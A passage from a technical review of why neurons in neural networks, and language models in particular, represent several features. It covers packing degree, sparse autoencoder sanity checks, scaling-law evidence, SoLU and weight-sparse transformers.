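- Recoverability: a single decoder achieves $R_i^2 \ge 1 - \varepsilon$ for every feature in $F$.

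The packing degree is the size of the largest such set, divided by the number of dimensions:

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{m} \max |F|$$

The packing degree depends on which decoders are allowed. Suppose two independent on-off features are stored with opposite signs in one dimension. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, their packing degree is 2 if the decoder can use a ReLU and each feature is active on at most 9 percent of inputs. If only linear decoders are allowed, the packing degree is 0, because no linear decoder recovers more than half of either feature's variance.

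Rotated features that stay perpendicular also have a packing degree of 0, since they don't overlap. In the toy model of chance collisions, the packing degree counts only the features that share a neuron, roughly $n^2/2m$ of them, so $\kappa \approx (n/m)^2/2$, which is at most one half. In a real network, values below 1 mean little, because tiny accidental overlaps satisfy the overlap condition.

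A packing degree above 1 is strong evidence of a shortage of dimensions. By the counting argument, a layer with more recoverable features than dimensions must have at least one mixed neuron. No rotation or change of seed could avoid this while the layer held the same features. But the extra features don't necessarily explain all the mixing. A layer with 1,000 neurons and 1,100 features could put two features on each of 100 neurons and one on each of the others. If all 1,000 neurons were mixed, something else would have to explain most of the mixing.

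A layer can have a packing degree of 1 or less and still have too few neurons for its computation. Computing the absolute values of 100 features without sharing neurons between features takes 200 neurons, so a layer with 150 neurons has enough dimensions to represent the features but too few nonlinear functions to compute their absolute values separately.

Linear probes, which predict a feature from a weighted sum of activations, are poorly suited to counting features. For uncorrelated features, the $R_i^2$ under a linear decoder sum to at most $m$, for much the same reason that capacities do. So at most $m/(1-\varepsilon)$ features can pass, and $\kappa$ cannot exceed 1.11 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, however many features the layer holds. A threshold after the probe makes the decoder nonlinear and removes this limit.

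A very flexible decoder creates the opposite problem. If two on-off features lie on separate axes, the decoder can also recover their AND, their OR and whether exactly one is on. Counting all five as features would give 2.5 per dimension, the same as for the pentagon. The definition excludes the last three because they have no directions of their own in the sum that makes up $h$. But someone who estimates directions by comparing average activations would also find one for AND.

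A list of neuron labels doesn't show how many features there are or the angles between their directions. Two neurons with two labels each could represent two features rotated from the neuron axes, or four separate features. Even a long list may repeat the same few features in different combinations.

The table summarizes the predictions. T marks those tested in small networks with known features, and I marks those inferred from the mechanism.

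| Cause | Widen the layer | Change the seed | Copy neurons and train on | Rotate the axes | Recoverable features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few dimensions | Overlap ends at one dimension per feature (T) | New groupings, unless the data favor some (I) | Loss falls, some features separate (I) | Some axes stay mixed (I) | Above 1 (T) |
| Too few neurons for computation | Mixing falls once each function has its own neurons (I) | New groupings, unless the data favor some (I) | Loss falls, some features separate (I) | Depends on the number of features (I) | Above or below 1 (I) |
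| Chance collisions | Mixed neurons fall as $n^2/4m$ (T) | New groupings (I) | Same loss, half the pairs separate (I) | Colliding pairs stay together (I) | At most 1 (I) |
| Rotation | No decline (I) | New mixtures (I) | Same loss, copies stay mixed (I) | One rotation separates all features (I) | At most 1 (I) |
| Imperfect training | Mixing can persist with spare neurons (T) | Loss and mixing vary (I) | Loss can fall (T) | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
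| A task that needs mixtures | Mixing stays (I) | Same mixtures (T) | Copies stay mixed (I) | Some axes stay mixed (I) | At most 1 (I) |

Most of the tests require some way to recognize a feature or a mixed neuron, and the usual methods can mislead.

### Neurons that respond to a word

In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa measured how much apparent mixing comes from shared word forms. They took 407 nouns and verbs, each with two distant meanings, from a corpus in which people had labeled the sense of each word. They paired sentences that used either the same word or different words, with either the same meaning or different meanings. For each pair, they measured the cosine similarity between the MLP neurons' activations at the target words.

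In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the same word with different meanings produced more similar activations than different words with the same meaning. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning.

To compare models, Ait Hou and Hwa divided this difference by the gap between the two extreme conditions (same word and same meaning versus different word and different meaning). The ratio was 0.45 for LLaMA-2-70B. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. Much of the effect probably comes from the input, because the word embeddings alone gave ratios between about 0.7 and 0.9.

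Among the pairs of inputs that activated GPT-2 neurons flagged as polysemantic, about 57 percent shared a word form. Every test word had several meanings, so this figure does not apply to text in general. When the researchers subtracted the estimated effect of word form from the neurons' scores, only 6.5 percent of the flagged neurons in layer 6 lost the label, and only 10.4 percent on average across layers. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds because they corrected only the 50 neurons most closely tied to each word.

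They also found that 67 percent of those neurons barely distinguished the word's two meanings. This is weak evidence that the neurons detect the word itself, because a neuron that fires for almost everything would also barely distinguish them. One sparse autoencoder latent (a learned direction with its own activation) responded about equally to both meanings of 232 words, and it fired on 47.5 percent of all inputs. The researchers say it encodes lexical form, but it can hardly be a detector for any particular word.

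### Patterns in random directions

People often label a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) tested whether such labels reveal anything special about a neuron, using sentence vectors from the final layer of the language model BERT. According to Shi and colleagues, annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the top-activating sets for single coordinates and 82 percent of those for random directions. They found one in only 14 percent of randomly chosen sets of sentences, so they weren't seeing patterns everywhere.

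With only 25 coordinates and 33 random directions, the experiment could have missed a true difference of up to about 20 percentage points. The coordinates also weren't MLP neurons with their own activation functions, so there was less reason to expect them to be special. The result still shows that a convincing label does not prove that a neuron is dedicated to the labeled feature.

The choice of text also matters. One coordinate received three confident but incompatible descriptions, each based on a different collection of text. Annotators found an average of 2.5 patterns per coordinate across four collections. Someone who looked at only one collection could easily have mistaken such a coordinate for a monosemantic neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this illusion partly to the narrow range of sentences in each collection and partly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space.

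### Features found in random networks

The number of latents in a sparse autoencoder doesn't measure how many features a network has, because the researcher chooses that number. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with 64 latents per dimension. They used open Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and versions of the same models with random weights.

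A language model wrote a description of each latent and then used the description to judge which highlighted tokens had activated that latent. In many settings, scores were similar for trained and random networks, but among the smaller models, random networks scored lower. Scores were near chance in a control where each occurrence of a token received a new random embedding.

However, most latents in the random networks responded to one or a few specific tokens, even in late layers, while those in the trained networks became less tied to single tokens with depth. Heap and colleagues suggest that text may already be in superposition when it enters the network, and that random layers may preserve or amplify this structure.

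This complicates the packing degree. A language model typically has tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary but far fewer dimensions, so the token embeddings must overlap. Since each position holds only one token, a nonlinear decoder can recover it. An untrained model can therefore have a packing degree well above 1 for token identities alone. Measuring what training adds would require comparing the trained network with an untrained one and counting features that go beyond single tokens.

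Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, they fixed its directions at random values. In another, they let the directions move but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table gives results for one type of autoencoder on a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how well single latents predict concepts such as sentiment. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as a city's country, without altering others.

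| Autoencoder directions | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed at random values | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The nearly frozen version also scored 0.88 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. High scores on these tests therefore don't show that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

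Trained autoencoders outperformed random baselines in most comparisons, so the claim that the two match is too strong. Across two models and three layers, the trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better on probing in 21 of 30 and on causal editing in 20 of 30.

The directions can also learn more than "nearly frozen" suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The constraint therefore prevents close alignment with most features but allows substantial partial alignment. The version with fixed directions is a cleaner control, and it did much worse on variance explained and causal editing.

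Autoencoders can also miss most of the features present. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of four types of autoencoder explained about 71 percent of the variance but found only 7 to 9 percent of the features. Counting only the features they found would give two or three per dimension instead of the true 32. The fourth type found 43 percent. When all features were equally common, the fourth type found 99.9 percent and the other three found almost none.

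Autoencoders can also overcount features. Shi and colleagues describe a test on data from two Gaussian clusters, in which an autoencoder with 1,000 latents scored better on reconstruction and sparsity combined than the best one with two latents. The training objective can therefore favor splitting a feature into many latents even when the data contain no finer structure.

Tests with known answers better separate learned features from artifacts. In a comparison on chess-playing transformers that Shi and colleagues also cite, autoencoders scored 0.48 for how well individual latents captured properties of the board. They scored 0.11 on a random transformer with the same architecture. Linear probes on the trained network scored 0.98, so the autoencoders missed much of the available information.

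Autoencoders also differ from one training run to another, which affects the seed test. In one experiment, 94 percent of an autoencoder's latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in a second autoencoder trained on the same activations. In another, autoencoders trained only to preserve the network's output learned different features with each seed. Before attributing a difference between two networks to their seeds, a researcher would need to train several autoencoders on each network and measure how much those autoencoders differ.

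## What is known about language models

Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a language model comes from each cause. Shi and colleagues report in their 2026 survey that no such measurement exists for any trained model, and no later study seems to have made one. At the time of the survey, nobody had reported a packing degree for the trained networks it covered either.

Some researchers still attribute polysemanticity to a shortage of neurons. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define it as one neuron encoding several features because the model has a limited number of neurons. This definition excludes incidental polysemanticity. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, are more cautious and list superposition as one of the field's core hypotheses.

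The existing evidence is indirect. Counts of features and the way loss falls as models get wider suggest a shortage, while results from language models trained to have cleaner neurons suggest that some mixing is avoidable.

### Millions of latents in one layer

If a layer holds far more features than it has dimensions, a sparse autoencoder might be able to find them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders of different sizes on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic. They counted a latent as dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

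| Latents in the autoencoder | Dead latents | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.03 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

On an average token, fewer than 300 latents were active, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

Anthropic has not published the model's size. If the stream had 10,000 dimensions, the largest autoencoder would have more than 1,100 live latents per dimension. This is possible in theory. According to Guo and colleagues' formula, storing $n$ features, with $a$ of them active at a time, takes about $a\ln(n/a)$ dimensions. For 300 active features out of 11.7 million, that is about 3,200 dimensions, up to a constant factor.

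The number of live latents depends heavily on the size of the autoencoder. An autoencoder with 32 times as many latents had about 11 times as many live ones, and the number showed no sign of levelling off. If the model had a fixed set of features and each autoencoder found every feature once, the number of live latents would stop growing.

One benign reason for the growth is that small autoencoders miss rare features. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is, the larger an autoencoder generally must be to have a latent for it. They consider even their largest set of features incomplete.

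The other reason is feature splitting. A small autoencoder may have one latent for quotation marks, while a larger one has separate latents for opening marks, closing marks and marks in computer code. The activations don't determine which set of latents is right. Shi and colleagues cite work by Leask and co-authors in which latents from one autoencoder break down into latents from another of a different size, and conclude that no single size is uniquely supported. Some features of language models also vary along curves or span several dimensions, and an autoencoder can split one such feature into many latents.

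Splitting alone could explain why latents outnumber dimensions only if it were extreme. In a layer with 10,000 dimensions, the average feature would have to split into more than 1,000 latents. But latents can also reflect structure in the text, since autoencoders produce many describable latents even for random networks. The counts make it likely that the residual stream holds more features than dimensions, but they can't be used to estimate how many neurons have to represent more than one feature.

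Templeton and colleagues analyzed the residual stream, whose coordinates are not neurons, partly because it is smaller than an MLP layer and so takes less compute to analyze. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, researchers decomposed the activations of 512 MLP neurons in a one-layer transformer into anywhere from 512 to 131,072 latents. In both studies, the researchers chose the number of latents.

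### How loss falls with width

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied how superposition affects a model's loss. They trained a model closely related to Elhage and colleagues' ReLU autoencoder on up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others. In many of their experiments, the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature was proportional to $1/i^\alpha$.

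Liu and colleagues controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay. Ordinary weight decay shrinks every feature direction a little at each step, and the directions for rare features disappear because those features appear too seldom in training to restore them. The network then stores roughly as many features as it has dimensions and drops the rest. They call this weak superposition. They also tried a reversed version that pulls the length of every direction towards 1. The network then stored nearly all the features, with overlaps, even when there were far more features than dimensions. They call this strong superposition.

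The data and the number of dimensions were the same in both cases, so whether features shared dimensions depended on the optimizer settings as well as on the shortage of dimensions. At equal width, the networks with stronger superposition had lower loss.

The two regimes lead to different scaling laws. Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the features that the network ignores:

$$L \approx \tfrac43 \sum_{i > m} p_i$$

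Here $p_i$ is the frequency of feature $i$, $m$ is the width, and $4/3$ is the mean square of an active feature's value. If the frequencies follow $1/i^\alpha$ with $\alpha$ above 1, the loss falls roughly as $1/m^{\alpha-1}$.

Under strong superposition, the loss comes from interference. When many directions share $m$ dimensions, their squared overlaps average about $1/m$, so the loss falls as $1/m$ for a wide range of frequencies. If the frequencies fall off steeply, with $\alpha$ above about 1.5, poorly separated rare features dominate the loss and the exponent rises to about $2(\alpha - 1)$.

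To compare this with language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. Token frequencies follow a power law with $\alpha$ close to 1. For 50,000 tokens with $\alpha = 1$, going from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions would lower the loss by about 18 percent under the weak-superposition formula and by half under strong superposition.

They fitted the losses of four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, to

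$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\gamma}} + L_0$$

where $L_0$ is the part of the loss that does not depend on model size. The fitted exponent $\gamma$ was $0.91 \pm 0.04$, so doubling the width removes about 47 percent of the part that does. Published results for the Chinchilla models give a similar exponent of $0.88 \pm 0.06$. Both are close to the value of 1 for strong superposition and far from what weak superposition would give.

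The match is suggestive, but other explanations could produce the same exponent. Larger models in these families are deeper as well as wider, so the fit cannot isolate the effect of width. Liu and colleagues argue that developers choose shapes that roughly balance depth and width. If so, the loss from limited depth would shrink at a similar rate. The fit also uses a separate value of $L_0$ for each model family and evaluation dataset, which makes a close match somewhat easier to get.

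Their direct measurements cover only the output head, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for each token. The rows of this matrix overlap, with a mean squared cosine of roughly $1/m$. That is also the average for random directions, so an untrained head would give a similar result. Overlap is expected because a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens has to fit into at most a few thousand dimensions.

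The head is therefore a clear case of necessary sharing, but no neuron's activation function acts on its input vectors. The result is not direct evidence about MLP neurons or about how many features the intermediate layers store.

Liu and colleagues did not study why language models would be in strong superposition without the reversed weight decay. One possible reason they mention is the cross-entropy loss. A token whose row is zero always gets a score of zero, so the model cannot make it less likely where it doesn't belong. A nonzero row lets the model give the token a negative score. Another possible reason is that there are fewer tokens than $m^2/2$, roughly the largest number of directions that can all overlap equally little. With $m = 1{,}000$ dimensions, that limit is about 500,000.

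Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, extended the idea from the output head to whole networks. They trained small language models with 152 combinations of depth, width and size, from 300,000 to 50 million parameters. For each model, they computed a measure that increases when the output responds more strongly to small changes in the input and when it responds more similarly to different inputs. Among models with the same number of parameters, those with lower loss tended to have lower values. The correlation was at least 0.95 at sizes of 10 million parameters and above, but weak and slightly negative at 1 and 1.6 million. The measure combines strength of response with overlap, and Sun and colleagues caution that it does not count features. It also cannot show whether a model of the same width could have had fewer overlaps.

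### Language models trained for cleaner neurons

Making a language model's neurons less polysemantic without changing its width should raise its loss if the polysemanticity is necessary, but not if it is incidental. Two projects at AI companies provide conflicting evidence on this.

Anthropic's *Softmax Linear Units* (2022) replaced the activation function of the MLP neurons and added a normalization step after it. The new function, called a softmax linear unit or SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by its share of a softmax over the whole layer:

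$$\mathrm{SoLU}(z)_i = z_i\,\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Neurons with large inputs therefore suppress the others. In a layer of four neurons, if a feature gives one neuron an input of 4 and the others 0, that neuron's activation before the normalization is 3.79, so the feature keeps 95 percent of its strength. If the feature is spread evenly, with an input of 2 to each neuron, the input vector has the same length, but every activation is 0.5 and the feature keeps only 25 percent of its strength.

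In randomized, blinded tests, people found an understandable property for a significantly larger fraction of neurons in SoLU models than in ordinary ones. SoLU alone made the models perform worse, but with the added normalization they performed about as well as ordinary ones. This suggests that at least some of the mixing in ordinary language models was avoidable.

The researchers also saw signs that SoLU had made some features easier to see while hiding others, which became even harder to interpret. This is possible because a feature spread over many neurons comes out of SoLU weak, but the normalization step can amplify it for later layers. People who inspect a neuron's strongest activations would miss such a feature. Some of the mixing may therefore have moved to where the test could not detect it, so we can't tell from the experiment how much disappeared.

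In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited the activations so that about 1 in 4 was nonzero. With so few connections, a neuron cannot easily read from or write to many features.

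They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same training loss.

In the small circuit for closing a string, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the place where the string ends. Gao and colleagues found that only some parts of this circuit had the same meaning in all the training text.

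Setting more of a model's weights to zero, while keeping the total number of weights fixed, made its circuits smaller but raised its loss. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models to reach the same capability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever come close to the efficiency of dense ones.

That figure doesn't measure how much a model gains from polysemantic neurons. Part of it arises because computers handle scattered nonzero weights inefficiently, and part because many neurons die during training. The sparsity limit can also rule out neurons that respond to only one feature, since detecting a complicated feature may require many connections.

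In a more informative comparison, they made the models wider but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed. The loss fell and the circuits became smaller, so more neurons helped even without more nonzero weights, as in Kong and colleagues' small networks. This fits the view that dense models mix features because neurons are scarce. But a wider matrix also offers more choices of which weights to keep, which could also explain the lower loss.

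In the more complex tasks, concepts were still often spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be inherently useful, or that their models, thousands of neurons wide, may still be too narrow. They point out that autoencoders for language models have millions of latents.

Features may also share a neuron by chance. If two features each depend on one neuron, they use the same number of nonzero weights whether those neurons are the same or different, so a limit on nonzero weights does not push training to separate them.

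*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) continues this work at the level of single weights, comparing weight-sparse models with dense ones, including Pythia-70M. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had their own explanations, far more than in the dense models.

Ordinary language models may be less tangled than this contrast suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits built from ordinary MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits built from autoencoder latents. If features lay at random angles to the neurons, each feature would involve a large share of the layer's neurons, so the sparse circuits are evidence against rotation as the main explanation for polysemanticity in MLP neurons.

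A circuit can be sparse on each input even if all its neurons are polysemantic, so sparse activation is not evidence that its neurons are monosemantic. In the earlier example with seven neurons and 21 ANDs, only two neurons are active when inputs 1 and 2 are on, yet every neuron takes part in six different ANDs.

### Do cleaner neurons help or hurt performance?

Wang, Di and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Learning from Emergence* that large models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. One of their reasons came from an experiment on Pythia models of three sizes. In each model, they switched off one neuron that responds to French text and measured the loss on text in several languages. The loss rose mainly on French text, but rose less in larger models. Shi and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Gurnee and co-authors, in which removing one such neuron raised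 the loss by 8 percent in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2 percent in one with 6.9 billion.

This does not show that larger models mix more features on each neuron. A larger model could instead have ten neurons that respond only to French, so losing one of them would do little harm.

Wang and colleagues then developed a training method that discourages monosemantic neurons, and they report that it worked well on language, image and physics-simulation tasks. To find these neurons during training, they score each activation $z$ by how far it lies from the neuron's average $\bar z$, relative to the neuron's variance $S^2$:

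$$\phi = \frac{(z - \bar z)^2}{S^2}$$

A neuron that fires rarely and strongly gets a high score, regardless of what makes it fire. If a neuron is on (1) for a fraction $p$ of inputs and otherwise off (0), its score when it is on is $(1-p)/p$. A neuron that responds to one feature found in 2 percent of inputs scores 49, and so does a neuron that responds to two unrelated features that are each found in 1 percent of inputs and never occur together. Any benefit of the method may therefore come from discouraging rare, strong activations, which is not the same as encouraging polysemanticity.

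Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, disputed the conclusion, finding no consistent relationship between model size and monosemanticity. By their measure, Pythia-410M was more monosemantic than Pythia-6.9B, but Pythia-1B was less monosemantic than Pythia-1.4B. They added that comparisons between models may be unreliable because they can differ in training data and methods.

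They also studied how a single model changes during direct preference optimization, which trains it to favor the answers that people prefer. Their measures of monosemanticity rose, especially in the earlier layers of GPT-2 models. When they added a training term that made activations less correlated, the models matched people's preferences better. They conclude that developers should encourage monosemanticity.

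Their measures are no more direct than Wang and colleagues'. One is the product of a neuron's bias and the length of its input weights. It comes from a toy model in which $n$ features, only one of them active at a time, share a plane as the corners of a polygon do. The product is then

$$\frac{\cos(2\pi/n)}{\cos(2\pi/n) - 1}$$

which is 0 for four features, −0.45 for five and −1 for six. The value for five agrees with the pentagon described earlier, where a bias of −0.31 left the active feature with a reading of 0.69, and $-0.31/0.69 \approx -0.45$. A more negative product therefore counts as more mixing.

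In the networks of Jermyn and colleagues, though, the monosemantic neurons were the ones with moderately negative biases. The two findings are compatible, because a negative bias lets a neuron pick out one feature from a crowded input. The product may indicate how crowded a neuron's input is, but it can't show whether the neuron responds to several features.

Llama models have no biases, so for these Yan and colleagues used cosine similarity to measure how much the layer's activations differ between inputs. Rotating the neuron axes does not change this measure, so a layer in which every feature has its own neuron gets the same score as a rotated version in which every neuron mixes several features. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* showed that shared words also raise the similarity.

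The two groups also mean different things by performance. Wang and colleagues studied gains from scale and accuracy on standard tasks, while Yan and colleagues' clearest results concern fine-tuning on human preferences. Neither group counted how many features each neuron represents in its experiments, so it remains unknown from this work whether a language model would perform worse with neurons that each represented fewer features.

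### How far the initialization estimate carries over

In Lecomte and colleagues' toy model, random initialization produces about $n^2/4m$ polysemantic neurons for $n$ features and $m$ neurons. Several of the toy model's assumptions do not hold in language models.

The toy model relies on an L1 penalty to narrow each feature down to one neuron, and developers do not normally train language models with such a penalty. They do often use weight decay, but it penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which stays the same when a feature spreads across more neurons at constant length, so it does not push features toward single neurons. The activation function and the Adam optimizer both distinguish the neuron axes from other directions, but no one seems to have shown that either produces the same winner-take-all process in a language model.

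The estimate also assumes that a neuron can separate two features by sign, which a ReLU neuron cannot do. The gated neurons in Llama models can have strongly negative activations, so two features with opposite signs could share a neuron. The factor of one quarter might be more relevant to gated models than to older ones, though nobody has tested this.

Features in language also occur together, while the toy model has only one active feature per input. In Claude 3 Sonnet, up to 300 of 11.7 million latents are active on an average token, so a typical latent is active on very roughly 1 token in 39,000. Two typical latents that are independent would therefore rarely be active together, which supports Lecomte's view that unrelated features seldom co-occur. Common features occur together far more often, so training would be more likely to separate them. The earlier comparison between co-occurrence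 and the strength of the penalty cannot determine which pairs stay unseparated, because language models have no such penalty.

Even if all its assumptions held, the estimate would limit how much chance collisions could explain. It applies only if there are at least as many neurons as features, so the number of mixed neurons is largest when the two are equal, with a quarter of the neurons representing two features each. With 10,000 features and 40,000 neurons, only about 625 neurons, or 1.6 percent, would be mixed. Chance collisions cannot be the main cause of polysemanticity if most neurons in a language model's layer are polysemantic, or if many respond to four unrelated things, like the neuron that Bricken and colleagues described. The estimate does not apply if the layer represents millions of features.

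These limits apply only to some kinds of avoidable mixing. In Jermyn and colleagues' networks trained at low learning rates, many neurons responded to hundreds of features even though the networks had spare neurons. Nobody has derived a formula for how often this happens, and it could be common in language models.

### Two causes on one neuron

The relative shares are hard to measure partly because a shortage of neurons and chance can affect the same neuron. Take the earlier example of a layer with 1,000 neurons and 1,100 features, where at least 100 neurons must carry two features. Suppose each neuron has one place for a positive weight and one for a negative weight. If the features land at random on these 2,000 places, the expected number of neurons with two features is

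$$\frac{1{,}100 \times 1{,}099}{2 \times 1{,}999} \approx 302$$

and about 202 neurons carry none. The shortage accounts for 100 of the mixed neurons, and chance for the other 202.

But individual mixed neurons can't be sorted into necessary and avoidable ones. Someone could choose any 202 of the 302 mixed neurons and move one feature from each to an idle neuron. This would use up the idle neurons and leave 100 mixed neurons, but which 100 depends on which neurons were chosen. The shortage of neurons determines how many have to be mixed, while the features that end up together are a matter of chance. The avoidable share can therefore only be defined for the whole layer, and calculating it requires knowing the smallest number of mixed neurons that would give the same loss.

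In a transformer, the two causes can also act at different points. MLP neurons read from the residual stream, which probably holds more features than it has dimensions. If it does, a neuron whose input weights match one feature also receives interference from many others. Whether the neuron responds to those other features depends largely on its bias, and therefore on how training went.

The networks of Jermyn and colleagues show this on a small scale. Their compressed input gave every neuron a mixture of features, and the starting biases and learning rate determined how many neurons stayed mixed. Many of the mixed neurons would probably have been clean if the input had given each feature its own dimension or if training had made their biases more negative. Because either change would have been enough, it makes no sense to ask what fraction of such a neuron's polysemanticity comes from the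 shortage of dimensions and what fraction comes from training.
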